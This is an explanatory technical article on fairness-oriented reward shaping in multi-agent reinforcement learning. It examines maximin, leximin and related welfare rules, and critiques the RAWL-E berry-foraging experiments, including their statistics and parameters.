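# Reward shaping that protects the worst-off agents in multi-agent systems

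## Agents, rewards and the idea of the worst-off

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, so each agent's actions affect the rewards the others can get.

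Usually each agent learns only from its own reward. An agent that earns points for eating learns to eat, and its points are the same whether or not its neighbour has any food. In reward shaping for the worst-off, the designer tries to change this by giving each agent an extra reward or penalty that depends on how the agent with the least is doing. The designer needs a way to measure how every agent is doing and a way to combine that measure with each agent's existing reward, and researchers disagree about both.

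### Markov games, rewards and returns

The standard model of agents in a shared environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed it for learning agents because the single-agent model of the time could represent a second agent only as a fixed part of the environment. The paper worked out only the case of two agents with exactly opposed goals, but the model allows any number of agents and any mixture of interests.

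*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes what happens in each time step of a Markov game. The environment is in some state, a description of the whole situation at that moment. All agents choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action leads to the next state, usually with some element of chance, and the environment then gives each agent its own reward, which can depend on what every agent did. An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

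Training aims at the return and not at the next reward. If an agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the two extremes on a tiny grid. At γ = 0 the agent ignores everything after the next step. At γ = 1 it has no reason to take the short way to the goal, since a detour pays just as much in the end. Murphy leaves the choice of γ to the designer, as with the reward itself.

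With one agent, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. "Best" is less clear when there are several agents, because each agent's return depends on policies that the others are still changing. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. The agents in an equilibrium are not necessarily well off.

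### How one agent comes to starve

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) simulates agents that forage for berries on a grid. An agent loses 0.01 health every time step and dies when its health reaches zero. Eating a berry adds 0.1, enough for ten more steps. In one scenario, tall agents see only the berries in trees and short agents see only those on the ground, but an agent can throw a berry to another.

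A simplified version has two agents, Tall and Short, with a single tree and nothing on the ground. Each step is one day. Both agents start with enough health for 20 days, and every fifth day one berry ripens, which only Tall can reach. Tall earns a reward of 1 for eating a berry and nothing for throwing it. One berry provides ten days of life, which is exactly what the two agents together use in five days, so the tree can feed both of them forever.

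If Tall eats one berry, throws the next to Short, and keeps alternating, both survive, and on day 20 each has 20 days left. But Tall gives up every second reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 from one berry to the next, eating every berry gives Tall a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while sharing gives 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3. A different discount factor changes the size of the gap, but eating every berry still earns more. So if training works as it should, Tall learns to eat everything, and Short dies on day 20, when Tall has 40 days left.

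(Woodgate and colleagues are kinder to their foragers. They pay 0.5 for a throw even to agents without any ethical term, so those agents have some reason to share.)

This problem differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which self-interest hurts both players. In Murphy's version, two players who betray each other get −3 each, while two who cooperate get −1 each. Mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, but both players would be better off cooperating. Tall's self-interest does not hurt Tall in this way. The outcome in which Short starves is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can gain unless another loses, because every berry for Short reduces Tall's return. As Murphy notes, Pareto optimality guarantees nothing about how the returns are divided among the agents. Finding fault with Tall's policy therefore requires a standard that compares one agent with another.

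### The well-being vector and four ways to judge it

Such a standard needs a number for each agent. Woodgate and colleagues use the number of days an agent can still survive. They count each berry in its bag as 0.1 health, add that to its current health and divide by the daily health loss. An agent with health 0.3 and two berries has (0.3 + 0.2) / 0.01 = 50 days. The well-being vector lists these numbers for all agents. On day 20, it is (40, 0) if Tall has eaten everything and (20, 20) if Tall has shared.

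Well-being in this sense describes an agent at one moment, while return adds up its rewards over time, so an agent with a high return so far may still be close to death. The formulas below work on either quantity. For example, *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) applies them to returns.

A welfare function turns the whole vector into one number for the group. Take four agents with well-being (2, 2, 5, 9).

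- The **sum** is 18.
- The **minimum** is 2. Maximin is the rule that prefers whichever outcome has the higher minimum.
- The **Nash product** multiplies the entries: 2 × 2 × 5 × 9 = 180. Some writers take the fourth root, which gives 3.66 and leaves every ranking as it was.
- **Leximin** sorts the entries from lowest to highest and compares two vectors place by place. The lowest agents decide; if they tie, the second-lowest decide, then the third-lowest. Strictly this is a ranking and not a number, which is awkward for a training method that runs on numbers.

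The rules lead to different choices when more than one outcome is possible. Suppose the same four agents could instead end up at (2, 4, 5, 5) or (3, 3, 3, 3).

| | (2, 2, 5, 9) | (2, 4, 5, 5) | (3, 3, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nash product | 180 | 200 | 81 |
| Place under leximin | third | second | first |
| Gini index | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0 |

Each vector wins under at least one rule. The sum favours the first, the Nash product the second, and both maximin and leximin the third, although it costs the group a third of its total to lift the worst-off by a single day. (The economist John Harsanyi objected to maximin on just this ground, that it can ask almost any sacrifice of the others for a trifling gain at the bottom.)

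Maximizing the sum of rewards, by contrast, can neglect the worst-off. Fan and colleagues point out that giving one user 10 and another 0 produces a higher sum than giving both 4. Weighting the rewards unequally does not reliably fix this. In their example, a delivery company trains an agent to complete as many deliveries as possible, and service to some places gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, the agent starts to neglect others.

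Fan and colleagues also describe a family of averages that connects these rules:

Wₚ(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary average, which for rewards of (2, 2, 5, 9) is 4.5. As p approaches 0, it approaches the fourth root of the Nash product, 3.66. At p = −1 it is 3.05, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum, 2. The lower p is, the more the poorest agents count. One can therefore see maximin as the limiting case of maximising the power mean.

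The minimum, at the far end, can fail a common test of fairness, the Pigou–Dalton principle, which says that welfare should rise when a better-off agent gives something to a worse-off one without the two trading places. If one day moves from the agent with 9 to the agent with 5, the vector becomes (2, 2, 6, 8). The Nash product rises to 192, but the minimum stays at 2. The minimum also stays at 2 if only one of the two worst-off agents gains a day, which is a more serious flaw in a rule that is supposed to protect them. Leximin counts both changes as improvements.

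Saying that an agent with 2 is worse off than an agent with 5 also assumes that the two numbers mean the same thing. Days of survival meet this condition fairly well. Rewards often do not, since a designer can score one agent in units and another in hundreds. Such a change of scale can alter who counts as worst-off, but it does not change how outcomes rank by Nash product. Fan and colleagues count this among the Nash product's practical advantages.

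The Gini index, in the last row of the table, measures only inequality, so it is not a welfare function. It is the sum of the differences between every two agents, divided by the number of agents times the total. For (2, 2, 5, 9) the six differences are 0, 3, 7, 3, 7 and 4, so the index is 24 / (4 × 18) = 0.33. Perfect equality gives 0. The index approaches 1 only in a very large group where one agent has everything; with four agents it cannot exceed 0.75. It ignores how much there is to share, so (1, 1, 1, 1) and (9, 9, 9, 9) both score 0. A group could lower its Gini index by reducing everyone to the level of the poorest, so it makes sense to read the index next to the minimum, as Woodgate and colleagues do.

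### Where the concern for the minimum comes from

Papers on this subject often call the rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Under his difference principle, social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, this means society should adopt the economic system that makes the least advantaged class better off than any other feasible system would, while upholding equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

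Almost every part of that differs from the berry case. The least advantaged are a class, such as unskilled workers, rather than whichever individual is worst off at the moment. Rawls measures their position in primary goods, which are things like income, wealth and positions of responsibility that people need whatever their plans are. He also looks at what they can expect over a whole life. Taking the minimum at every time step can give a quite different result. If two agents have (1, 9) one day and (9, 1) the next, the minimum is 1 on both days, though each agent has a total of 10 over the two days.

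Rawls's reasons do not carry over easily either. He asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, and he uses maximin as a rule of choice to argue against plain utilitarianism. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later said that maximin alone cannot justify the difference principle. The principle's strongest competitor would guarantee everyone a decent minimum and then maximise average utility. Nobody in a society run this way would face a grave risk, so maximin's extreme caution would not be warranted. Against this competitor, Rawls relies mainly on reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should gain only in ways that also benefit the worse-off. He also appeals to citizens' self-respect and their willingness to keep supporting their institutions.

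Software agents such as Tall and Short have neither self-respect nor institutions, so a rule that scores their individual actions uses Rawls's formula without his whole argument. Calling the rule Rawlsian is not in itself a reason to adopt it. The reason has to come from the application, for instance that a system should not let one member fail while the others have plenty to spare.

In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen set out the lexicographic form of Rawls's rule, now usually called leximin, and derived it from axioms about how to compare people's welfare. He and other critics also objected that an index of income and wealth leaves out the special needs of people with serious disabilities, who may get less out of the same goods. The question in the title of his Stanford lecture, *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), arises even on a grid of berries. If two agents have the same number of berries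 but the health of one decays twice as fast, that agent is much worse off when measured by days of survival.

### Adding a term to the reward

None of these rules changes what Tall learns so long as Tall's reward stays the same. Reward shaping changes the reward. In its general form, which Murphy writes as r′ = r + F, the designer takes the reward r that comes from the environment and adds a further term F. Here r is the base reward, F is the ethical term, and a number w, the ethical weight, sets how much the ethical term counts:

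r′ = r + w × F

Engineers mostly use shaping to help an agent find rare rewards, by giving it extra rewards along the way. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the extra rewards instead. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that earns something extra for each contact with the ball learns to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. An added term can change which policy is best, unless it takes a special form called potential-based shaping. Engineers usually want to avoid such a change, but shaping that protects the worst-off is meant to cause it, since Tall's best policy under the base reward kills Short. Agents may still learn to collect the added reward in unintended ways.

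A designer must then decide what the ethical term measures and how to weigh it against the base reward. In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the acting agent can receive, on top of its own reward, a term for the average prospects of others, for the harm it does to those prospects compared with the starting state, or for the prospects of whoever would be worst off. The agent's own reward and the added term are each multiplied by a "caring coefficient". Setting the added term's coefficient to 0 makes the agent purely selfish, while setting the other coefficient to 0 makes it ignore its own reward.

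The game of Chicken can be used to work out what such a weight does. Two drivers head towards each other. In Murphy's payoffs, each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The outcome (6, 6) has the highest sum, product and minimum of the four outcomes, but it is not an equilibrium, because either driver can go from 6 to 7 by staying on course.

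Suppose we add w times the minimum of the two payoffs to each driver's payoff. When the other driver swerves, swerving is then worth 6 + 6w and staying on course is worth 7 + 2w, so swerving is better once w exceeds 1/4. (When the other driver stays on course, swerving was already better.) If we add w times the sum of the payoffs instead, the comparison is between 6 + 12w and 7 + 9w, and w must exceed 1/3. The units matter too. If the designer measures the ethical term in units ten times smaller, its values are ten times larger and a tenth of the weight is enough. A weight of 0.3 therefore means little unless we know what it multiplies. Here it is enough to prevent the crash with the minimum but too small with the sum.

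## The case for a sanction on every change in the minimum

The simplest ethical term depends only on whether the minimum rose or fell. An agent gives itself a fixed bonus if its action raises the lowest well-being in the group, and an equal penalty if its action lowers it. Woodgate and colleagues used this rule for their berry-foraging agents and named the method RAWL-E. They call the bonus or penalty a self-directed sanction because it affects only the agent that issues it. They intend the positive sanction to resemble the happiness of having helped someone and the negative sanction to resemble guilt.

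### Why start from a principle

RAWL-E comes out of research on norms, the standards of behaviour that a group of agents comes to share. An agent can pick up norms from others by copying experts, returning favours, or inferring a rule when others seem to act against their own interest. Woodgate and colleagues object that such methods take existing behaviour as the guide to good behaviour. If the tall agents in a garden have always eaten whatever grows in the trees, a newcomer that learns from them will do the same, and further watching will only confirm the habit. The fact that agents behave in a certain way does not imply that they ought to, a problem philosophers call the is-ought gap.

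Maximin is justified by argument rather than by what the tall agents happen to do, so an agent that applies it can depart from a norm that everyone around it follows. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) give much the same reason in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, a follow-up that mixes maximin with other principles. They argue that an agent that learns from others without looking for better options may perpetuate an injustice. Woodgate (2025) adds a practical advantage in *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*. When someone asks why an agent gave its berry away, the designer can point to the principle and to philosophers' reasons for it.

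This works as an argument against copying, but it supports principles in general, not maximin in particular. "Maximise the total" is also a principle that some philosophers defend, and an agent that followed it would be just as independent of local custom. To prefer maximin, Woodgate and colleagues need a second argument, that maximising the total can sacrifice a minority for everyone else's benefit. That is a claim about what fairness requires, and people dispute it. Woodgate accepts that every principle has some counter-intuitive implications, that reasonable people hold different moral beliefs, and that a designer who builds in one doctrine may impose it on people who reject it.

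### From two minima to one reward

A RAWL-E agent observes its own health, the berries in its bag, the distance to the nearest berry and the well-being of every agent in the group. (The last item is a lot to know about one's neighbours. Woodgate and Ajmeri list inferring it from local information as future work.) On its turn the agent can move one square, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. The part of the program that Woodgate and colleagues call the ethics module then works out the sanction:

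1. It reads the well-being of all agents before the action and again afterwards.
2. It finds the minimum of each of the two vectors.
3. It compares the two minima and returns the sanction F:
   - F = +ξ if the minimum rose
   - F = 0 if the minimum stayed the same
   - F = −ξ if the minimum fell
4. The agent adds the sanction to its base reward, r′ = r + F, and learns from the sum.

In the experiments, ξ is 0.4. In the earlier notation, r′ = r + w × F, ξ corresponds to the ethical weight w, and the ethical term F can only be +1, 0 or −1.

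RAWL-E uses a deep Q-network with standard training. This neural network estimates the return an agent can expect from each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. To improve the estimates, the agent stores past steps and repeatedly draws 64 of them at random. For each one, it compares the network's estimate with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state, then adjusts the network to reduce the error. A second copy of the network, which the agent refreshes every 50 steps, supplies the estimate for the next state so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. The network receives only the sum r′, so a bonus of 0.4 for helping Short has the same effect on it as 0.4 from any other source.

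Here is one decision with numbers, with well-being in days of survival as before. (The formula in the paper divides by −0.01 instead of 0.01, which would make every well-being negative and turn the best-fed agent into the worst-off. The minus sign is presumably a slip.)

| Agent | Health | Berries | Well-being in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 0.70 | 2 | 90 |
| Short | 0.20 | 0 | 20 |
| Third agent | 0.45 | 0 | 45 |
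| Fourth agent | 0.60 | 1 | 70 |

The minimum is 20 days. If Tall throws a berry to Short, Tall drops to 80 days and Short rises to 30 days, so the new minimum is 30 days and the sanction is +0.4. The base reward for a throw is 0.5, which makes r′ = 0.9.

If Tall eats the berry instead, its health rises by 0.1 and its bag loses a berry worth 0.1, so its well-being stays at 90. The minimum stays at 20 and the sanction is 0. A RAWL-E agent's base reward for eating is 0.8, so r′ = 0.8, which is 0.1 less than for throwing. (This ignores the day of life that agents lose at every step, which can lower the minimum.) An agent without the ethics module would get 0.5 for throwing and 1.0 for eating.

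Tall would earn no bonus for a throw to the third agent, because Short would still be at 20. The sanction therefore encourages Tall to help the agent that needs it most, but Tall would get the same 0.4 for raising the minimum by one day as for raising it by ten.

### How the agents record norms

A further part of the program, the norms module, keeps track of habits. It stores each one as an if-then rule, for instance that an agent with high health and a medium number of berries throws one when a neighbour's well-being is low. Each rule has a fitness score:

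fitness = number of uses × r′ × λ^age

where λ is a decay rate, so that old habits fade. Every ten steps the agent checks its list and, if it has grown too long, deletes the least fit rules. A rule becomes a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it. In a group of four this means all of them, because three out of four is only 75%.

In the published algorithm, the network alone picks the agents' actions, without using these norms. The norms module records what happened, and the norms summarize what the agents learned from their rewards.

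The is-ought argument contrasts agents that apply a principle with agents that copy their neighbours. The experiments don't test this contrast, because their comparison group consists of ordinary deep Q-network agents, which learn from their rewards and copy nobody. The experiments can therefore show whether the sanction helps, but not that a principle works better than imitation.

The RAWL-E agents developed stronger habits of throwing than the comparison group. In the appendix to the full version of their paper, Woodgate and colleagues give the average number of uses of a cooperative norm, meaning one that ends in a throw. It was 26.58 with RAWL-E and 14.61 without it in the scenario with tall and short agents, and 41.94 and 26.32 in a scenario with garden plots. Average fitness was also higher with RAWL-E, at 57.62 against 25.61 in the first scenario and 64.34 against 46.50 in the second.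 The fitness figures are weaker evidence because fitness includes r′. A throw that lifts the minimum counts for 0.9 in a RAWL-E group and 0.5 in the comparison group, so RAWL-E norms would score higher even if both groups threw equally often.

(The effect sizes printed beside these numbers seem to be wrong, and for the number of uses the mistake makes RAWL-E look worse. An effect size here is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The paper gives 0.25 and 0.26 for the number of uses, but its own means and standard deviations imply about 0.64 and 0.54.)

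RAWL-E norms were also more general. After Woodgate and colleagues merged similar rules, one of the norms was that an agent with high health throws. They count this generality as a strength because the norm covers more situations. But the norm depends only on the giver's health and not on who is hungry, so an agent that follows it is generous without necessarily looking after the worst-off.

### Results in the two harvests

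Both scenarios start with four agents and 12 berries, and a new berry grows at a random place whenever an agent eats one. The capabilities harvest is the one with tall and short agents, on a grid of 8 by 4 squares. In the allotment harvest, on a grid of 16 by 4, each agent can pick only from its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. Agents can throw berries to each other in both. Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test episodes for each kind of group, and each episode ended after 50 steps or when all four agents had died. The averages were:

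| | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL-E | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
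| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode in steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL-E does better in every row. Minimum well-being rose by about half in the allotment harvest and by about a third in the capabilities harvest. Total well-being rose too, so the lower Gini index did not come from making everyone worse off. Woodgate and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in the capabilities harvest to crowding, because the agents there have to get around each other to reach the berries. They report the same pattern in the other settings they tried, including groups of two agents and different numbers of berries.

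The baseline was not an easy one to beat, either, since its agents also earned something for every throw.

In the allotment harvest, RAWL-E raised total well-being by 16% over the baseline's 51.50, the figure in Woodgate and colleagues' table. Their text mistakenly gives the baseline as 20.60, which would mean that RAWL-E almost tripled it, but 20.60 is the total number of berries that the RAWL-E agents ate.

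Even that gain is a little puzzling, because a throw moves ten days of life from one agent to another without changing the total. Something else must have raised it, such as agents picking more berries or dying later. The paper points to higher consumption, but the rise in berries eaten was not statistically significant.

### How much the statistics can bear

In the allotment harvest, the worst-fed agent's berry count rose from 3.79 to 4.50, but this increase was not significant either at Woodgate and colleagues' threshold of p < 0.01. This might seem to undercut the whole result, because it suggests that the worst-off agents lived longer without getting more to eat.

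The test looks odd, however. With an effect size of 0.27 and 2,000 episodes on each side, the difference would lie more than eight standard errors from zero, far past any usual threshold. With 50 values on each side, which is the number of steps in an episode, it would lie only about 1.35 standard errors from zero, which is indeed not significant.

The captions of the graphs also suggest that Woodgate and colleagues combined all the episodes into one curve per group and then compared the 50 points on one curve with the 50 points on the other. If so, the test on berries was a poor one. The count of berries eaten starts at zero and climbs throughout the episode, so the points on each curve are widely spread whether or not anyone shares, and that spread can hide a real gain. (A count that climbs steadily from 0 to 8 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. The baseline's reported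 values are 3.79 and 2.43.)

For minimum well-being, the same procedure would have the opposite effect. Averaging over 2,000 episodes removes most of the luck in individual episodes, so the points lie close together and the difference looks huge. The reported effect sizes are 3.09 in the allotment harvest and 3.71 in the capabilities harvest, where 0.8 already counts as large. They measure the difference between two smooth curves, not how reliably a RAWL-E group protects its worst-off member in a single episode.

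The paper also does not mention training either kind of group more than once. Deep Q-networks trained from different random seeds can turn out quite differently, and thousands of test episodes with the same trained agents do not reveal that variation.

### The health parameters

The health settings printed in the paper cannot have produced the results. An agent starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step, so it can last 500 steps without eating. No agent should die in a 50-step episode, and even one that never ate would have 450 days left at the end. Yet the reported minimum is between 5.81 and 10.82 days. The baseline groups in the capabilities harvest also lasted only 38 steps on average, and an episode ends early only when all four agents are dead.

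The alternative settings in the appendix do not explain this. The fastest health loss that Woodgate and colleagues list is 0.1 per step and the lowest starting health is 5.0, so an agent with both still lasts 50 steps.

So either a parameter is misprinted or something the paper leaves out drains health much faster. The real values could be checked in the code, which Woodgate and colleagues have released. The comparison between the two groups can still hold if both ran on the same settings. But it is unclear how many berries a minimum of 10.82 represents, and a situation like the one in the worked example, with Short at 20 days, could not arise under the printed settings.

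If agents did die during the episodes, it also matters whether dead agents stay in the well-being vector. If Short dies and drops out, the minimum jumps to the third agent's 45 days, and the formula can give an agent +0.4 for an action that merely coincided with Short's death. If Short stays in the vector at zero, the minimum is zero for the rest of the episode, and the survivors get no bonus or penalty for anything they do to each other. Woodgate and colleagues define the vector over all agents, which suggests that dead agents stay in it, but they also remove dead agents from the grid. In the follow-up, Woodgate and Ajmeri count only living agents.

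### Two versions of the penalty

Woodgate and colleagues give two different rules for the penalty. In Equation 2, an agent gets −0.4 when the minimum falls. But in section 4.3, which describes the rewards for the experiments, an agent gets −0.4 when it could have raised the minimum and chose to do something else.

When Tall eats its berry, the minimum stays at 20, so the penalty for lowering the minimum does not apply and Tall keeps its 0.8. But Tall could have thrown the berry to Short, so under the penalty for a missed chance, eating is worth only 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Conversely, if the minimum falls and no available action could have raised it, an agent loses 0.4 under the first penalty and nothing under the second.

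Many people judge lowering the minimum, which is a harm, very differently from missing a chance to raise it, which is a failure to help. Maximin does not make this distinction, because it requires an agent to choose the available option with the highest minimum. If Tall eats while Short starves, Tall violates maximin even though Short is no worse off than a moment before. A penalty for missed chances is therefore closer to the principle that RAWL-E is meant to implement.

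A penalty for harm also applies to very little in the berry world. An agent cannot take berries out of another's bag. If Tall picks the last berry that Short could have reached, Short's well-being does not change, so Tall is not penalised. Apart from the daily loss of health, the minimum falls only when an agent throws a berry and is the worst-off afterwards. Since throwing requires 0.6 health, that agent would still have at least 60 days left, and nobody in the group would be close to starving. The formula would therefore penalise an agent for giving a berry away, but not for taking the last one another agent could reach.

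The missed-chance rule is harder to implement, though, because it requires knowing how every other available action would have changed the minimum. The designer can work this out on a small grid with known rules, but most environments would require a model that predicts the effects of actions. The ethics module in the published algorithm receives only the two well-being vectors and has no information about alternatives, so it cannot apply the missed-chance rule. Until we know which rule the agents trained on, the results don't clearly support either one.

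### Whether the sanction did the work

The two groups also had different base rewards. RAWL-E agents received 0.8 for eating a berry and 0.8 for finding one, while baseline agents received 1.0 for each. Woodgate and colleagues chose the lower values because RAWL-E agents can collect bonuses that baseline agents cannot, and they did not want RAWL-E agents to look better merely because they received more reward. Both groups received 0.5 for a throw, 1 for surviving the episode and −1 for dying.

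They describe this as making the comparison fairer, but a lower reward for eating makes throwing more attractive even without a sanction, because what an agent learns to do depends on how the rewards for different actions compare. The appendix shows another difference that favours throwing. A baseline agent loses 0.2 when it tries to throw without a berry, without enough health or without anyone to throw to. A RAWL-E agent loses only 0.1, so it is penalised less while learning to throw.

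For Tall's decision, the immediate rewards are:

| | Throw to Short | Eat | Advantage of throwing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| RAWL-E base rewards without a sanction | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| RAWL-E, penalty for lowering the minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| RAWL-E, penalty for a missed chance | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |

The change in base rewards moves the balance by 0.2 towards throwing. That is a third of the total shift if the agents trained with the penalty for lowering the minimum, and a fifth if they trained with the penalty for a missed chance. The base rewards alone do not make throwing the better choice in either case; under the first penalty, that requires ξ above 0.3.

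The sanction therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement. But this is a guess based on a single decision, and agents learn from returns over a whole episode, in which a small change in the reward for eating recurs many times.

Two more groups of agents would have separated the effect of the sanction from that of the changed base rewards. One would have RAWL-E's base rewards but ξ = 0, so any gain over the baseline would be due to the smaller reward for eating and the smaller penalty for failed throws. The other would keep the baseline's rewards and add the sanction of 0.4. If its worst-off member did as well as the worst-off in the RAWL-E groups, changing the base rewards would have been unnecessary.

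## The case for also counting the agents at the minimum

RAWL-E's sanction depends only on whether the minimum changes, so it doesn't reward helping just one of several agents tied at the bottom. If someone raises the second agent in (2, 2, 5, 9) from 2 to 4, the minimum is still 2 and the helper gets no reward from it.

Harm can go unsanctioned in the same way. If an action takes one day from the middle agent in (3, 4, 6), the result is (3, 3, 6). Two agents are now at the minimum instead of one, but the sanction is still 0.

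*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple version of the first case, with two agents, one state and two actions. Agent 1 receives a reward of 1 per step under either action. Agent 2 receives 1 for action a and 2 for action b. Over H steps, always choosing a gives the agents (H, H), and always choosing b gives them (H, 2H). Choosing b doubles agent 2's total without reducing agent 1's, but the minimum is H either way. A designer who looks only at the minimum therefore has no reason to prefer b, even though a is not Pareto optimal.

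This can change what an agent learns to do. Suppose Tall has two berries, Short and the third agent both have 20 days left, and the fourth agent has 70. Throwing one berry to each of the two would raise the minimum to 30, but only the second throw moves it. With RAWL-E's rewards, Tall gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for the two throws and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for eating both berries. So Tall eats, although the same sanction made throwing the better choice when Short alone was worst off. If both throws earned the bonus, they would bring 1.8 and Tall would throw. (These sums leave out the daily loss of health and the discount factor. Discounting would not make throwing the better choice without the extra bonus.)

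### The two-step rule

The remedy is to compare the number of agents at the minimum before and after an action whenever the minimum has not changed. Let m be the minimum and c the number of agents at it before the action, and let m′ and c′ be the same quantities afterwards.

1. Compare the minima. If m′ > m, the ethical term F is +1. If m′ < m, it is −1.
2. If m′ = m, compare the counts. If c′ < c, F is +1. If c′ > c, it is −1. If the counts are equal too, it is 0.

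In the first example above, the count falls from 2 to 1 and the helper earns the bonus. In the second, it rises from 1 to 2 and the agent responsible receives the penalty.

The minimum has to take priority over the count. A rule based only on the count would reward an agent for changing (2, 2, 9) to (1, 2, 9), because making one of the two tied agents worse off leaves only one agent at the minimum.

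When well-being comes in whole numbers, the single score m − c/n can combine both steps, where m is the minimum, c is the number of agents at the minimum, and n is the total number of agents. The count can change by at most n − 1, so c/n changes by less than 1 and cannot outweigh a change in the minimum. The score for (2, 2, 5, 9) is 1.5, and for (2, 4, 5, 9) it is 1.75.

As described in their papers, RAWL-E and PriENE (Woodgate and Ajmeri's method for mixing maximin with other principles) use only the minimum and do not count the agents at it. Their public code could include variants that the papers leave out. The worst-off term that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose also uses only the minimum. There seems to be no published experiment with the count rule, so the analysis here works from its definition.

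| Before | After | Minimum only | Minimum plus count | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5, 9) | (2, 4, 5, 9) | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| (3, 4, 6) | (3, 3, 6) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 2, 9) | (1, 2, 9) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (2, 5, 9) | (2, 3, 9) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (2, 5, 9) | (2, 5, 19) | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 8, 8, 8) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | +1 | +1 | +1 |

### Why not use leximin itself?

As long as the same agents are present before and after, the count rule never contradicts leximin. If the minimum changes, leximin ranks the lists by that change, because the minimum is the first entry in the sorted list. If the minimum stays the same and the count falls from c to c′, the old and new lists match in their first c′ entries. The next entry is still the minimum in the old list but is higher in the new one, so leximin ranks the new list higher. If the count rises, the same argument with the lists swapped shows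 that leximin ranks the old list higher.

But the count rule often gives 0 when leximin ranks one outcome above the other. If one agent falls from 5 days to 3 while another stays at 2, neither the minimum nor the count changes. Fan and colleagues describe monotonicity as the most basic requirement of a welfare function. It means that welfare should rise if one agent gains and nobody loses. Leximin meets this requirement, but the count rule meets it only for gains by agents at the minimum. In the two-action example, if agent 2 received 2 for action a and 3 for action b, the totals would be (H, 2H) and (H, 3H), and the count rule would score them equally.

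The same holds for the Pigou–Dalton principle. The count rule rewards every Pigou–Dalton transfer to an agent at the minimum, even when several agents are tied there, but transfers between agents above the minimum do not affect the reward.

It might seem better, then, to use leximin for the sanction. A sanction of fixed size only requires a verdict on which of two vectors is better, and leximin can supply that. The trouble is in the fifth row of the table. Tall has 9 days left and picks a berry worth ten more, while another agent has only 2 days left. Nobody has lost anything, so leximin gives +1, and Tall collects its full ethical bonus for feeding itself. Under the count rule Tall gets 0, and it can earn the bonus only through what happens at the bottom. For a sanction of fixed size, the count rule therefore looks like the better choice, even though it is the cruder ranking. (A designer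 could instead make the leximin sanction smaller for changes higher up the list, but would then have to choose how much smaller.)

PriENE partly fills the gap in a different way. It gives each agent the mean of three sanctions, which are for the changes in the minimum, the total and inequality. Inequality is the sum of every agent's distance from the average. When (2, 2, 5, 9) becomes (2, 4, 5, 9), the minimum stays at 2, but the total rises and inequality falls from 10 to 8, so the agent receives two thirds of a full bonus if the three sanctions are the same size.

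The other two sanctions can also cancel out. Suppose (3, 4, 6) becomes (3, 3, 8), so that one agent drops to the minimum while the best-off agent gains two days. The total rises and inequality grows, so the mean of the three sanctions is 0, while the count rule gives −1.

### Three agents pay for one

In the last row of the table, one agent gains one day and three agents lose six days each, so the total falls from 25 to 8. All three rules reward this change. The number of agents at the minimum rises from 1 to 4, but the counting rule compares that number only when the minimum stays the same, and here it has changed.

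A defender can reply that each of the three losers still has 2 days, which is more than the first agent had before. Anyone who objects to the change is asking the first agent to stay worse off than the objector would ever be. This reply compares agents one at a time, without adding up their losses. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles in computer science, describes maximin as aiming to guarantee every individual something better than the worst case, and the reply fits that aim.

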